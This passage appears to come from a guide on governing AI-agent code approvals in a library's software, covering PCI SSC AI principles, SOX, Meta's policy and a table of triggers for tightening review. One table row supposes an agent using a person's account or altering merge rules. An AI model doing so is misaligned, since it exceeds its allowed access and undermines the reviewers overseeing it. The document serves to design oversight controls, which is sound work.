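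PCI SSC's separate guidance on AI, *AI Principles*, advises that AI systems should not give management-level approvals, because they can't accept responsibility, and that no organisation should fully automate the process from writing software to deploying it. It recommends giving each AI system its own credentials, making it easy to disable, and logging its actions so that one person can answer for them. Where possible, the logs should include prompts and reasoning. An AI system may still advise on an approval and carry out the decision afterwards. For software patches, the guidance accepts that a person may give anything from a blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. The library's signed exception for spelling corrections resembles a blanket approval, though an assessor might not accept the comparison.

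These principles are advice, apart from a reminder that existing requirements still apply when a company uses AI. PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also describes its AI work as guidance and high-level principles. Of the security texts discussed here, this guidance comes closest to covering agent-written changes, but none of the texts sets a binding rule specifically for such changes.

The main US law on financial reporting is SOX, which requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reports, including controls over changes to the software that produces the figures. Meta keeps all SOX-related code out of its automatic approval system, and Adams and colleagues say that constraints on such code require human judgement. This is one company's policy and doesn't show that the law forbids automatic approval. A company subject to SOX should ask its auditor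 before relying on an agent's approval for such code.

### When to change the rules

Audit results are of little use unless the team has agreed in advance what it will do about them. The library could use these triggers:

| What happens | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody read harms borrowers | End the exemption for that kind of change the same day | Any developer |
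| An agent uses a person's account or alters the merge rules | Revoke its access and review everything it approved | Any developer |
| One tier has three reverts in a month | Read all three, then decide whether to tighten the rules | The tier's owner |
| Review misses more than half of the serious planted faults | Add a reviewer to the affected tier until a new test goes better | Either senior developer |
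| The team adopts a new model or rewrites its agent's instructions | Suspend exemptions that relied on the old record | The exemption's owner |
| People have read 30 changes of one harmless kind and reverted none | Exempt that kind for six months | Both senior developers |

Tightening the review rules should be easier than loosening them, because an unnecessary pause wastes some reviewers' time, while an exemption granted too early can harm borrowers. Meta can likewise pause automation for any use that triggers a safety incident, but a runbook needs a clean 60-day record before its changes can land without a person reading them. The library should test its own pause before it needs one by turning off Copilot's approvals and checking that a spelling correction then waits for a person's approval.

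Some triggers will go off by chance. If a tier has 50 merges a month and 2 percent of them are usually reverted, it will have three or more reverts in about 8 percent of months, or roughly once a year, even if nothing has become worse. This is why the response to three reverts is to read them. A rule that stopped all merging would cause a needless shutdown most years, and the team would soon learn to ignore it.

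The library should loosen only one rule at a time and track the newly exempt changes separately, because an overall fault rate can hide faults in them. An agent can prepare the evidence for the decision, but it should not make the decision or be able to edit the thresholds. To loosen a rule on fines or personal data, the two senior developers should also need the agreement of the library's manager, who would have to explain a mistake to borrowers.
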